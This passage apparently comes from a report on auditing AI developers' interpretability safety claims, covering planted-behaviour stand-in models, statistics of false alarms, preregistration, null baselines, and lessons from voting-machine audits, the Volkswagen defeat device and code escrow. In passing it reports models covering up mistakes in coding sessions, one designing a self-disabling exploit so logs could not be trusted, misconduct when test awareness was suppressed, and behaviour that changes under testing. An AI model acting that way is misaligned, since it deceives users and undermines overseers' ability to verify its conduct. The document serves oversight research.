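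AuditBench's main models have 70 billion parameters, Pando's have 2 billion and those of Szablewski and colleagues have about 1 billion. A developer may argue that its own model is much more capable and represents deception more clearly, so the method would work better on it. The reviewer can test part of this argument by running the method on models of several sizes from one family. If the method caught 40% of planted lies at 4 billion parameters, 55% at 12 billion and 70% at 27 billion, the developer's argument would gain support, though the trend might not continue at larger sizes. If the figure stayed at 40%, the stand-ins' smaller size would be a weak explanation for the missed lies.

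Reasoning length is a bigger difference between the stand-ins and the developer's model. Pando's models answer yes or no, and most AuditBench conversations are short, while the cover-ups in the Mythos Preview card happened in coding sessions with many steps. A method that reads one activation before a one-word answer doesn't have to find the right moment in a long transcript. Adding reasoning to a stand-in is also difficult. Arcadia Alignment found that the share of replies with properly formed reasoning had fallen from 100% to 56% on one Qwen-based AuditBench model. The reviewer should include some stand-ins that reason at length, such as the 13 models Cooney and colleagues trained to study lie detectors, and report their results separately.

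### A procedure for the reviewer

1. Write down the developer's method as a fixed recipe, including the relative depth of the layer, the tokens it reads, the alarm threshold and any language model that interprets the output. Adjust it only on models that won't be in the test.
2. Choose at least two base models from different families, and at least three ways of planting each behaviour, including distillation. Many planted models are free to download, among them a replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) of the model from the 2025 auditing game.
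3. Confirm that each planted model shows its behaviour when it should, rarely shows it otherwise, and can still hold a normal conversation and follow instructions.
4. Add models with nothing planted. Some should be untouched, and others should have had the same amount of narrow training on a harmless subject.
5. Hide which model is which from the people or agents who run the method, and let them answer "nothing found".
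6. Give a second group the same number of queries and the same investigator model, but no access to internals.
7. Report misses and false alarms for each kind of model, not just an average.

The harmlessly trained models in step 4 are easy to forget. This invented example shows why they matter.

| Models audited | Audits | Audits that reported a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20 | 0 |
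| Trained on a harmless subject | 20 | 12 |
| Behaviour planted with documents | 20 | 18 |
| Behaviour planted by distillation | 20 | 12 |

The method mostly detects narrow training, as the results on the harmlessly trained models show. Without those models, it appears to catch 75% of planted behaviours with no false alarms. It reports a hidden behaviour in the distilled models no more often than in models that have none.

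Testing only a small number of clean models also leaves the false-alarm rate very uncertain. If 20 independent audits produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and the reviewer would need 59 such audits to lower that limit to 5%. Even then, 59 versions of Llama would all share one base model, so the limit wouldn't apply to Claude.

Before running the test, the reviewer should also write down what would break the comparison with the deployed model. Suitable conditions include:

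- The method needs the original model for comparison, but the developer ran it on the final model alone.
- The group without access to internals does just as well.
- The success rate depends heavily on the base model or on how the researchers planted the behaviour.
- The method works on short replies but not on long sessions.

The stand-in should also suit the claim. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes between worst-case models, which make a problem as hard as possible, natural models, which show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and constructed models, which researchers train to have the property they want to study. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to hide, the reviewer needs to test it on worst-case models, because passing on a model that flatters everyone wouldn't be relevant to that claim.

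### What a failure shows

How much a test should change the reviewer's mind depends on how hard the stand-in is. Suppose a method that works on the deployed model would pass the stand-in test with probability $p$, and one that doesn't would pass with probability $q$. Passing multiplies the odds that the method works by $p/q$, and failing multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The probabilities in this table are invented.

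| Stand-in | $p$ | $q$ | Effect of passing on the odds | Effect of failing on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | × 6 | × 0.74 |

Narrowly trained models with obvious traces are easy stand-ins, so a method's failure on them is much more informative than its success. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that tools that struggle with a simple rule over ten labelled fields in Pando are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. Success on distilled models would be much stronger evidence that a method works.

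A failure on one model can also disprove a general claim that no number of successes on other models could prove. If a developer argues that a model isn't lying when its deception features are inactive, one model that lies while those features are inactive disproves the rule. *The Secret Agenda* reports such a case with Gemma Scope.

The developer can reply that its method needs a larger model or a better dictionary. That may be true, but the developer should then say which difference would make the method work, and test it. The best test is to plant a behaviour in a copy of the deployed model. The reviewer should choose the behaviour and keep it secret from the team that runs the method. The copy would match the deployed model in size, architecture and earlier training, so the main remaining doubt would be whether a planted behaviour resembles one that arose by itself.

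## Finding out what was tried and not reported

Tests on stand-in models measure how well a method works when someone follows a fixed procedure. A developer investigating its own model may have tried dozens of procedures before one gave a clear result, and may report only that one in its system card. A reviewer needs to know roughly how many attempts the developer made to judge whether the result is more likely to be real or due to chance.

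### The choices behind a result

Psychologists call the choices that researchers make along the way "researcher degrees of freedom". An interpretability result involves at least seven.

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Layer | A natural language autoencoder on one layer exposed a hidden motive that one on a later layer missed |
| Dictionary size | A larger dictionary offers more features to search, so more of them match a concept by chance |
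| Feature | A search for "deception" can return many candidates, and the developer may report the one that was active at the right moment |
| Prompts | Steering Sonnet 4.5 caused misconduct in artificial temptations but not in a test about financial crimes |
| Steering strength | Anthropic tuned the strength for Sonnet 4.5 by looking for the largest effect that left the writing mostly intact |
| Metric | A brief signal raises a feature's maximum strength but hardly changes its average |
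| Stopping point | Researchers who stop at the first satisfying explanation won't find a rival one |

Three options for each choice would give 2,187 combinations.

Trying many analyses isn't misconduct. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its understanding of how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. Lindsey's team picks an interesting question and experiments freely with features, probes and steering until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. This approach produced the Sonnet 4.5 steering results, among others. But it involves a lot of searching, so a reviewer should concentrate on the final check.

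### The arithmetic of twenty tries

Suppose a developer steers a model at five layers and four strengths, which makes 20 tries. None of the directions has any real effect, but each try has a 5% chance of looking like a success. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one spurious success is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

or 64%. Repeating the search on three sets of prompts would raise it to 95%.

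Tries like these usually aren't independent, because a direction that seems to work at one strength will often seem to work at the next. If all 20 always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success by luck would be 5%. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 34%, and it falls to about 14% at a correlation of 0.9. The chance can also be higher than the 64% for independent tries if one try tends to succeed when the others fail, but this rarely happens with different settings of one experiment.

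A reviewer who knows the number of tries can ask for stronger evidence from each. For 20 tries, dividing a 5% significance threshold by 20 gives 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a spurious success at or below 5%, whether or not the tries are related. If they are closely related, this threshold is stricter than necessary, and the reviewer may reject a real effect.

The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn drew attention to the problem in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). According to Mahale's summary in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), they argued that undisclosed flexibility lets an analyst present almost anything as significant. Psychologists responded to a later replication crisis with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests and preregistration, which means recording a plan before seeing the results. Some journals now accept papers based on the plan alone.

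### Dead salmon in interpretability

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability and adds a new test. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers of the real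 BERT beat those on the random copies.

The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since a probe can recover much of it from the tokens alone. But a developer that compared its probe only with guessing could wrongly conclude that the model had learned this information in training.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Correcting for the number of tests removed the false positives in the dead salmon study, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit the same model equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability.

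In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. When they widened the network's layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

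Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so a chat model may be less ambiguous than these toy networks suggest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in real language models and found them common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Two circuits can also differ without contradicting each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that did the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether this also happens with circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs.

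A successful experiment can support an explanation that doesn't reflect the model's computation. Researchers call such an explanation an interpretability illusion. For example, replacing part of an activation can change the output as predicted by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for steering it, but a developer explaining why a model hid a mistake needs to identify the pathway the model used.

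### Different settings, different circuits

In a later study, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections.

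Across three small language models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56 when the examples were redrawn at random from the same dataset and about 0.80 when the prompts were reworded. Changing the analysis settings could leave hardly any overlap. In one model, a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit for the task was only 0.07. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets.

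In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced some of this variation with a search method that is less sensitive to the choice of examples. They also argue that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. If they are right, that variation comes from the model itself, and a developer that tested only one wording could describe a real circuit but still be wrong about the behaviour in general.

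Peer review doesn't reliably settle such disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

### A negative result that changed a research programme

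In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a detailed account of a failure. They had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

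An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation than on the original, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

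The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and removed those differences before training the probes. Without that help, the linear probe might have learned the formatting.

The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It said that this result alone would not have justified the change, but other groups had reported similar failures. One of those groups remarked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on how few negative results researchers had published. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the group wrote that it was "initially tricked by promising results". The SAEs' advantage disappeared each time the researchers tried hard to find a strong competing method. If they had stopped earlier, they could have published a positive result in good faith.

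That December, DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as copying error without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

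Anthropic's team has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. Such work is more urgent because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The new direction also makes unreported attempts more important, because researchers investigating a single incident have many possible explanations to try and little data to choose between them.

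### Registering a plan and keeping a log

A developer can explore freely on early snapshots of a model, then write a plan before testing the final version. The plan should fix each of the seven choices in the table, the number of runs, and the result that would count against the claim. The developer should give the reviewer each plan as soon as it writes one. Otherwise, the developer could write ten plans and mention only the one that worked.

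Mahale offers a good example of preregistration in interpretability research. Before running the main experiments, Mahale published the analysis plan and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. A dated file lists every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result.

Some of the most valuable safety findings are surprises that a developer couldn't have included in a plan. The developer should still report them, label them as exploratory, and register a new test to confirm them.

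The reviewer also needs a log of the experiments that came before the plan. For each run, the log should give the model version, settings, date and result, and say whether the result appears in the system card. Software can record most of this automatically. To check that the log is complete, the reviewer can pick random jobs from the records of the developer's computing cluster and ask for the matching entries. AI investigators, like the one Anthropic uses, can run far more experiments than a person, but those experiments are also easier to count if the developer keeps the investigators' transcripts.

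### Giving random directions the same chances

A null baseline needs the same freedom as the real analysis. If the developer tried 20 settings and reported the best, it should also try 20 settings for each random direction and compare the best results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general formula for such tests. If $B$ is the number of null runs and $k$ of them do at least as well as the real one, then

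$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

For example, suppose the developer's best setting reduces cover-ups by 12 percentage points. The developer repeats the whole search with 99 random directions, and three of them reduce cover-ups by at least 12 points. Then $p$ is 4/100, or 4%. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the 20 tries depend on one another, because the random directions went through the same 20 tries.

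This would take 1,980 extra steering experiments. Using only 20 random directions would cut that to 400, but the smallest possible $p$ would then be 1/21, or 4.8%. Other null baselines take much less computation. A developer can shuffle the labels on a probe's training examples and reuse stored activations, or rotate the activations at random.

The baseline has to suit the claim. Running the search on shuffled labels shows whether it can find a pattern in noise. Testing a snapshot from before a certain stage of training shows whether the pattern already existed. Testing a model with random weights shows whether the result depends on training at all. Researchers used this baseline to discover that feature labels can score well on untrained models. The random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained are a similar baseline for SAEs. None of these baselines can rule out a second explanation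 that fits the trained model equally well.

### Fresh prompts from the reviewer

The reviewer can also write new prompts and ask the developer to run its chosen setting on them once. In the example with 20 independent tries, the search produces a spurious success 64% of the time. A spurious success has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test at the same threshold, so the chance that the developer finds one that also passes is about 3%.

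A fresh test also gives a fairer estimate of an effect's size. The largest of many results is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. This applies to the highest misconduct rate in the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiments, 8–9%.

The test needs enough prompts to detect infrequent misconduct. If steering causes misconduct in 8% of situations, a test with 20 prompts will find none 19% of the time, and a test with 50 will find none about 1.5% of the time. The reviewer should also keep the prompts secret until the developer has fixed its settings, and write new ones for the next model. New prompts can't correct a misleading label if they have the same flaws as the old ones.

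### Specification curves

With a specification curve, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and show all the results in order, with the settings that produced each one. The reviewer can then see whether the conclusion holds across most settings or depends on a few.

Mahale did this for a standard task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. The grid covered seven kinds of choice, with options taken from published software. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about how the model does the task. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, placed it mainly in the late layers.

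Part of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers mattered most, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. The search therefore found something real, but not reliably enough for two analysts to be confident of agreeing. The study covers one task on one small, old model, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit and so dropped out.

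Mahale proposes that companies use such evidence in official documentation only if the most common conclusion holds for a large enough share of the settings. The most lenient standard in the study requires at least 80%. A developer could estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points by running 100 randomly chosen combinations.

The reviewer should approve the grid of settings before the developer runs the tests. In Mahale's study, the random seed made almost no difference to the conclusions, so a developer could make its result look robust by including many seeds and few layers.

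### Proposed guidelines

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for auditing interpretability research. Their examples include testing on random or complete data instead of chosen cases, reporting negative results, running null baselines, and confirming correlations with experiments. They also propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, partial results and criticisms at any time, instead of leaving them scattered across forums and private messages. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They think nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it.

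The platform would help most with open models, because anyone can rerun experiments on them. For a closed model, the developer would have to submit the failed experiments itself.

### Why developers might refuse

Developers can object that a full log would reveal their methods to competitors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that companies can learn from one another's safety work. But Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. METR, for example, described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but didn't publish its prompts or code. A developer could similarly show the full log to a reviewer in confidence and publish only how many layers, features, strengths and prompts it tried, which would reveal little to a competitor.

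The security objection is stronger. Attackers could learn from a list of failed probes which kinds of deception the developer can't detect, and so could a future model if the list ended up in its training data. This is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but not from a trusted reviewer, and it doesn't justify withholding the number of failures.

Registration applies only to the final test, so researchers who worry about losing the freedom to follow a hunch can still explore before then. Some will also worry about the extra work. Logging software and null baselines that are quick to run reduce it, though a full steering baseline can still take a lot of work.

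A developer may also fear that readers will mistake a long list of failures for evidence of an unsafe model, especially if its competitors publish nothing. A standard format for all developers would make this misreading less likely. Until one exists, the reviewer can explain in the report that most failed experiments are a normal part of research.

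## How voting machines, car emissions and escrowed code are checked

Companies that make voting machines and car engines also keep their software secret, but outsiders have found ways to check it. In California, computer scientists read the code of voting machines. In the Volkswagen scandal, researchers measured the cars' exhaust emissions. Some US states require vendors to deposit their code with a third party in case officials need it later.

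### California's review of voting machines

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each system, one team read the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it), another attacked the machines, and a third studied the documentation.

In *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (2007), Blaze, Cordero and colleagues report that their team of eight had about six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code. They worked in an alarmed room with a safe, and destroyed the material afterwards. They estimated that an engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so reading everything once would take one person about four years. They concentrated on the parts most likely to affect security, and moved on whenever they had strong evidence of a weakness.

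They found weaknesses throughout the system. The cryptographic keys were written into the software and were apparently the same in every machine, so anyone who obtained one machine could extract the keys that protected elections across California. Wagner adds in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* that one of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". In all three systems, malicious code could spread from a single voting machine to every machine in a county. According to the California Secretary of State, Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and restored it under stricter conditions.

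The Sequoia team said its method was particularly unlikely to find a back door hidden by a malicious programmer. The team also didn't check that the source code matched the programs running on the machines, and it lacked the full set of tools needed to compile the code and compare the two.

A reviewer with full access to an AI model's weights would have the same problem. They might find a fault that refutes a safety claim, but finding none would be weak evidence that no well-hidden fault exists. Programmers divide source code into functions with names and purposes, but a model's weights are more like a compiled program that never had source code, so the reviewer would also have less to work with.

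### Checking an election without trusting the code

Because code is hard to check, *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable error in the result. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test. If the machine also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check, it passes, because officials can count the paper. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election.

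Rivest and Wack don't think the usual checks are an adequate substitute. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software doesn't show that the software is correct. Parallel testing can reveal a fault but not whether the fault changed the result. It can also miss faults. One system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes held only 3,000, and 4,400 votes disappeared. Rivest and Wack think parallel testing would probably not have caught this.

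Officials rarely need to count all the paper ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give a simple rule for a comparison audit, in which officials compare each chosen ballot with the machine's record of it. For a risk limit of 10%, they can stop after $n$ ballots if

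$$n \ge \frac{4.8 + 1.4\,(o_1 + 5o_2 - 0.6u_1 - 4.4u_2)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the numbers of ballots on which the machine overstated the lead by one and two votes, respectively, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the same for understatements.

Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The margin is 5% of the ballots cast, so the audit can stop after 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots if it finds no discrepancies. If one of those ballots is a vote for the runner-up that the machine gave to the winner, the audit must check 236 ballots in total.

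Such a small sample is enough because a wrong result would require many wrong records. For the reported winner to have lost or tied, the machines must have overstated the lead by at least 500 votes. Each ballot can contribute at most two, so at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%, must be wrong. The chance that 96 random ballots include none of them is

$$0.975^{96} \approx 0.088$$

which is below the 10% limit. The total number of ballots hardly matters. In 2008, Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote in California, where people cast 13.7 million ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed the win by examining about 97 ballots, using a method that doesn't need the machines' records of individual votes. With 52% of the vote, they would have needed about 3,860.

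All of this depends on reliable paper records. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. They prefer ballots that voters mark themselves, because voters may not look at a machine's printout. Rivest and Wack point out that a blind voter may need software to read the printout aloud, so a system can be software-independent for most voters but not for everyone.

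### Is there a paper ballot for a model?

Some safety claims can be checked against something close to a paper ballot. If a developer claims that its model reports test results truthfully in coding sessions, a reviewer can pick sessions at random, rerun the tests on the saved code and compare the results with what the model told the user. The saved code and the computer's own logs serve as the ballots, and the reviewer doesn't need features or probes. But the model must not be able to alter those records. In one of the Mythos Preview cover-ups, the model designed an exploit that would disable itself after use, so logs within a model's reach aren't safe from tampering.

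Safety claims also usually lack the margin that makes election audits efficient. A few misread ballots won't change the result if the winner is 500 votes ahead, but one false report from a model might cause serious harm. If the model gave false reports in 2.5% of sessions, checking 96 sessions would probably find one. If it did so in one session in 10,000, the reviewer would need to check about 23,000 sessions for a 90% chance of finding one.

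There is no known equivalent of a paper ballot for hidden objectives. A ballot is useful because the voter marks or checks it independently of the counting software, and nobody makes an independent record of what a model is trying to achieve. The model's written reasoning is more like a printout that no voter has checked, because the model itself produces it. The training data records only what the developer used to teach the model, which may differ from what the model learned. Researchers come closest to having an independent record with stand-in models, because they know which behaviour they tried to plant.

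A claim that a deployed model has no hidden objective is therefore software-dependent in Rivest and Wack's sense. For software-dependent voting systems, they suggest requiring manufacturers to submit a formal proof that the software is correct. AI developers can't write an equivalent proof without a precise definition of a hidden objective, which researchers haven't agreed on.

A developer can sometimes replace a claim about a model's internals with one that is easier to check. For example, it could keep backups that the model can't reach, instead of arguing that the model doesn't intend to destroy files. A reviewer can test whether the backups work. Backups wouldn't help with harms that nobody can undo, such as leaking a secret.

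### Measuring Volkswagen's cars on the road

The tests that exposed Volkswagen began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesel cars sold in the United States to show European legislators that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on various routes in California. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

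Two of the cars were Volkswagens. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The researchers did not need access to the engine software, only emissions measurements taken outside the official laboratory test, in which a car follows a published speed profile on rollers.

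However, the measurements didn't explain the excess. The researchers submitted their final report in May 2014. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), notification of a voluntary recall followed that December, but Volkswagen's engineers didn't admit to California's regulator until September 2015 that they had used a "defeat device", which makes emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the test.

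### What the engine software explained

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the device operated by studying the software of an engine controller that Bosch made for Volkswagen and other carmakers. They got some copies of the software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and others from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's technical descriptions of the software, which are not generally public. Contag and colleagues couldn't be certain that these documents were authentic, but they checked that important parts matched the code.

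When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software assumed that the car might be in a test. It then tracked the time $t$ since the car first exceeded a set speed and the distance $d$ it had travelled. Later versions compared these with up to seven profiles, most of which matched known emission tests. The car stayed within profile $k$ as long as

$$L_k(t) \le d \le U_k(t)$$

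where $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the shortest and longest distances allowed at that time. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software ruled out a test and could switch to settings that produced more pollution. The method could afford to mistake some ordinary driving for a test, as long as it never mistook a test for ordinary driving.

Bosch's documents call the variable that controlled this switch the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Anyone who searched the variable names for "test" or "emissions" would have missed it. Contag and colleagues identified its purpose from the measurements that set it and the engine functions it changed. A reviewer should check a feature's label the same way, by finding out what activates the feature and what happens when it changes.

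They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the same logic in other versions of the software. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 files and was at least a hundred times faster than laboratory testing. In four files from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions, the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel.

CurveDiff can miss defeat devices that work differently. Contag and colleagues had to analyse the Fiat 500X by hand, after a German environmental group accused its maker of exceeding emission limits. They found that after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, a simple timer made the software reduce how often the car cleaned the device that traps nitrogen oxides. Official tests are short, so a timer can defeat them without recognising any particular test. Fiat Chrysler had denied using a mechanism to detect tests.

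### What carries over from the emissions case

In the Volkswagen case, outside measurements revealed the discrepancy, and access to the software then allowed researchers to explain it. Contag and colleagues had an easier job because they already knew roughly what to look for. An AI reviewer could likewise first compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, then ask for access to the internals to explain any difference.

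The comparison is harder for a model. A car emits nitrogen oxides whenever the engine runs, and a regulator can compare the amount with a legal limit, but a model may deceive someone only once in thousands of sessions. Most records of ordinary use are private conversations that the developer holds. A reviewer can set up realistic tasks through an ordinary account, but the model may still identify them as tests.

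Explaining such behavior is also harder in a model than in a car. Engineers designed Volkswagen's device, and someone had drawn a diagram of it. A model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In that case there is no diagram, and the developer might not know about the behavior either.

Manufacturers applying for US approval must also disclose every auxiliary emission control device on a vehicle, justify each one and state which parameters it senses (ICCT 2016). A similar rule for AI could require developers to list every known way in which signs of a test change a model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, would have had to list the misconduct that appeared when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, a result it published voluntarily. A reviewer who found an undisclosed internal result could then establish a violation without proving intent to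 deceive. The rule wouldn't reveal effects that the developer hadn't found.

### How code escrow works

The source-code review and the firmware analysis both required copies of the software. To make sure that copies exist, a company can place its material in escrow with an independent third party, which releases it only under agreed conditions.

California's current law, published in Counsel Stack's *California § 19212*, requires an exact copy of a voting system's approved source code to reach an approved escrow facility within ten business days of certification. The agency that tested the system sends the copy directly, so the vendor can't deposit a different version from the one tested. The deposit must include instructions that would let a neutral party turn the source code into a program identical to the one on the machines.

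California's Secretary of State can have reasonable access to the escrowed code for several purposes, including investigating voting equipment and checking that a machine runs the approved software. The *California Code of Regulations* also bars the vendor and the escrow company from having financial interests in each other. Once a system has been used in an election, nobody may change its escrow deposit, and a modified version needs a new deposit.

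California tested its power to open an escrow deposit during the 2007 review. Election Systems & Software (ES&S) had 30 days to provide the code for InkaVote Plus, a system that only Los Angeles County used. After 87 days it had sent some equipment but no code, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Systems & Software, Inc. Violates State Certification* (2007). Bowen, the Secretary of State, then asked the escrow company for its copy, apparently the first such request by any US state. Techdirt's *E-Voting Company Agrees To Let California See Its Source Code* (2007) reports that ES&S agreed within a week to provide the code, though with angry threats. The deposit gave Bowen leverage because ES&S could no longer block a review by refusing to cooperate. ES&S still delayed the review, and the report on InkaVote's code came out more than two months after the one on Sequoia's.

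North Carolina's law puts more responsibility on the vendor's management. The General Assembly's *Voting systems* requires the chief executive to swear that the code in escrow is the code in use, and to make sure that this stays true. It is a felony to wilfully break the escrow rules or to substitute code in a working system without telling the state.

### How deposits fail

An escrow deposit can be incomplete. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Diebold told a North Carolina court in 2005 that it probably couldn't deposit all of the other companies' software in its machines, including Windows. Diebold then withdrew, which left only one approved vendor in the state (Robertson, 2005, *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, Associated Press). eWeek reported that the state compromised by letting vendors say where those companies had placed their own code in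 escrow.

An incomplete or unreadable deposit may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. California doesn't require the escrow company to verify what it receives, although the Secretary of State can audit a deposit for cause. Under the regulations, a vendor can also obstruct a county's demand for access by filing a sworn objection that the conditions for access haven't been met. The escrow company must then keep the deposit closed.

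Even a complete deposit is of limited use unless it matches the installed software. In a trusted build, a neutral party compiles the source code under controlled conditions and calculates a hash of the resulting program. Officials can then compare that hash with the hash of the program on each machine.

The comparison itself can go wrong. In 2020 a Texas examiner, Brian Mechler, tested a script that ES&S supplied for the comparison. If the reference hash was missing, the script reported no problem. CITP Blog's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* notes that federal certification had missed the fault. Another Texas examiner, Hurley, objected to taking the reference hash from the system under test, because someone who alters the program could also alter the reference. ES&S later revised its process. In February 2024 its officials performed a trusted build and a hash check in front of state examiners,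 according to the Texas Secretary of State.

An AI reviewer should copy the examiners' approach and test the checking procedure with cases that ought to fail, such as a missing hash, a file with one changed weight, or an older snapshot of the model.

### What a model escrow would have to contain

A neutral party can't do a trusted build of a large model. Retraining it would cost far too much and normally wouldn't produce identical weights. What they could rebuild is the evidence. They would load the weights, run the developer's scripts and see whether the figures in the system card came out again, within a margin that the developer had stated beforehand. For that, the deposit would need at least the following:

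| Deposit | Why a reviewer would need it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the released model and of every snapshot that supplied evidence | Much of Anthropic's white-box evidence comes from early snapshots |
| Architecture code, tokeniser, hidden instructions and safeguards | The same weights can behave differently with other safeguards, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Dictionaries, transcoders, probes, steering directions and natural language autoencoders, with their layers, scaling and thresholds | A retrained tool may divide up the same activations differently |
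| Transcripts, probe training examples, calibration sets and random controls | Without them, nobody can recalculate hit rates or false-alarm rates |
| Analysis scripts, software versions and random seeds | Small choices can change a circuit or a completeness score |
| The investigator and judge models, with their prompts | A figure such as the 43% for evaluation awareness depends on them |
| The log of experiments, including failures | A reviewer can count how many attempts came before the published result |
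| A hash of every file, and a list linking each published claim to its files | The reviewer can tell whether anything is missing or has changed |

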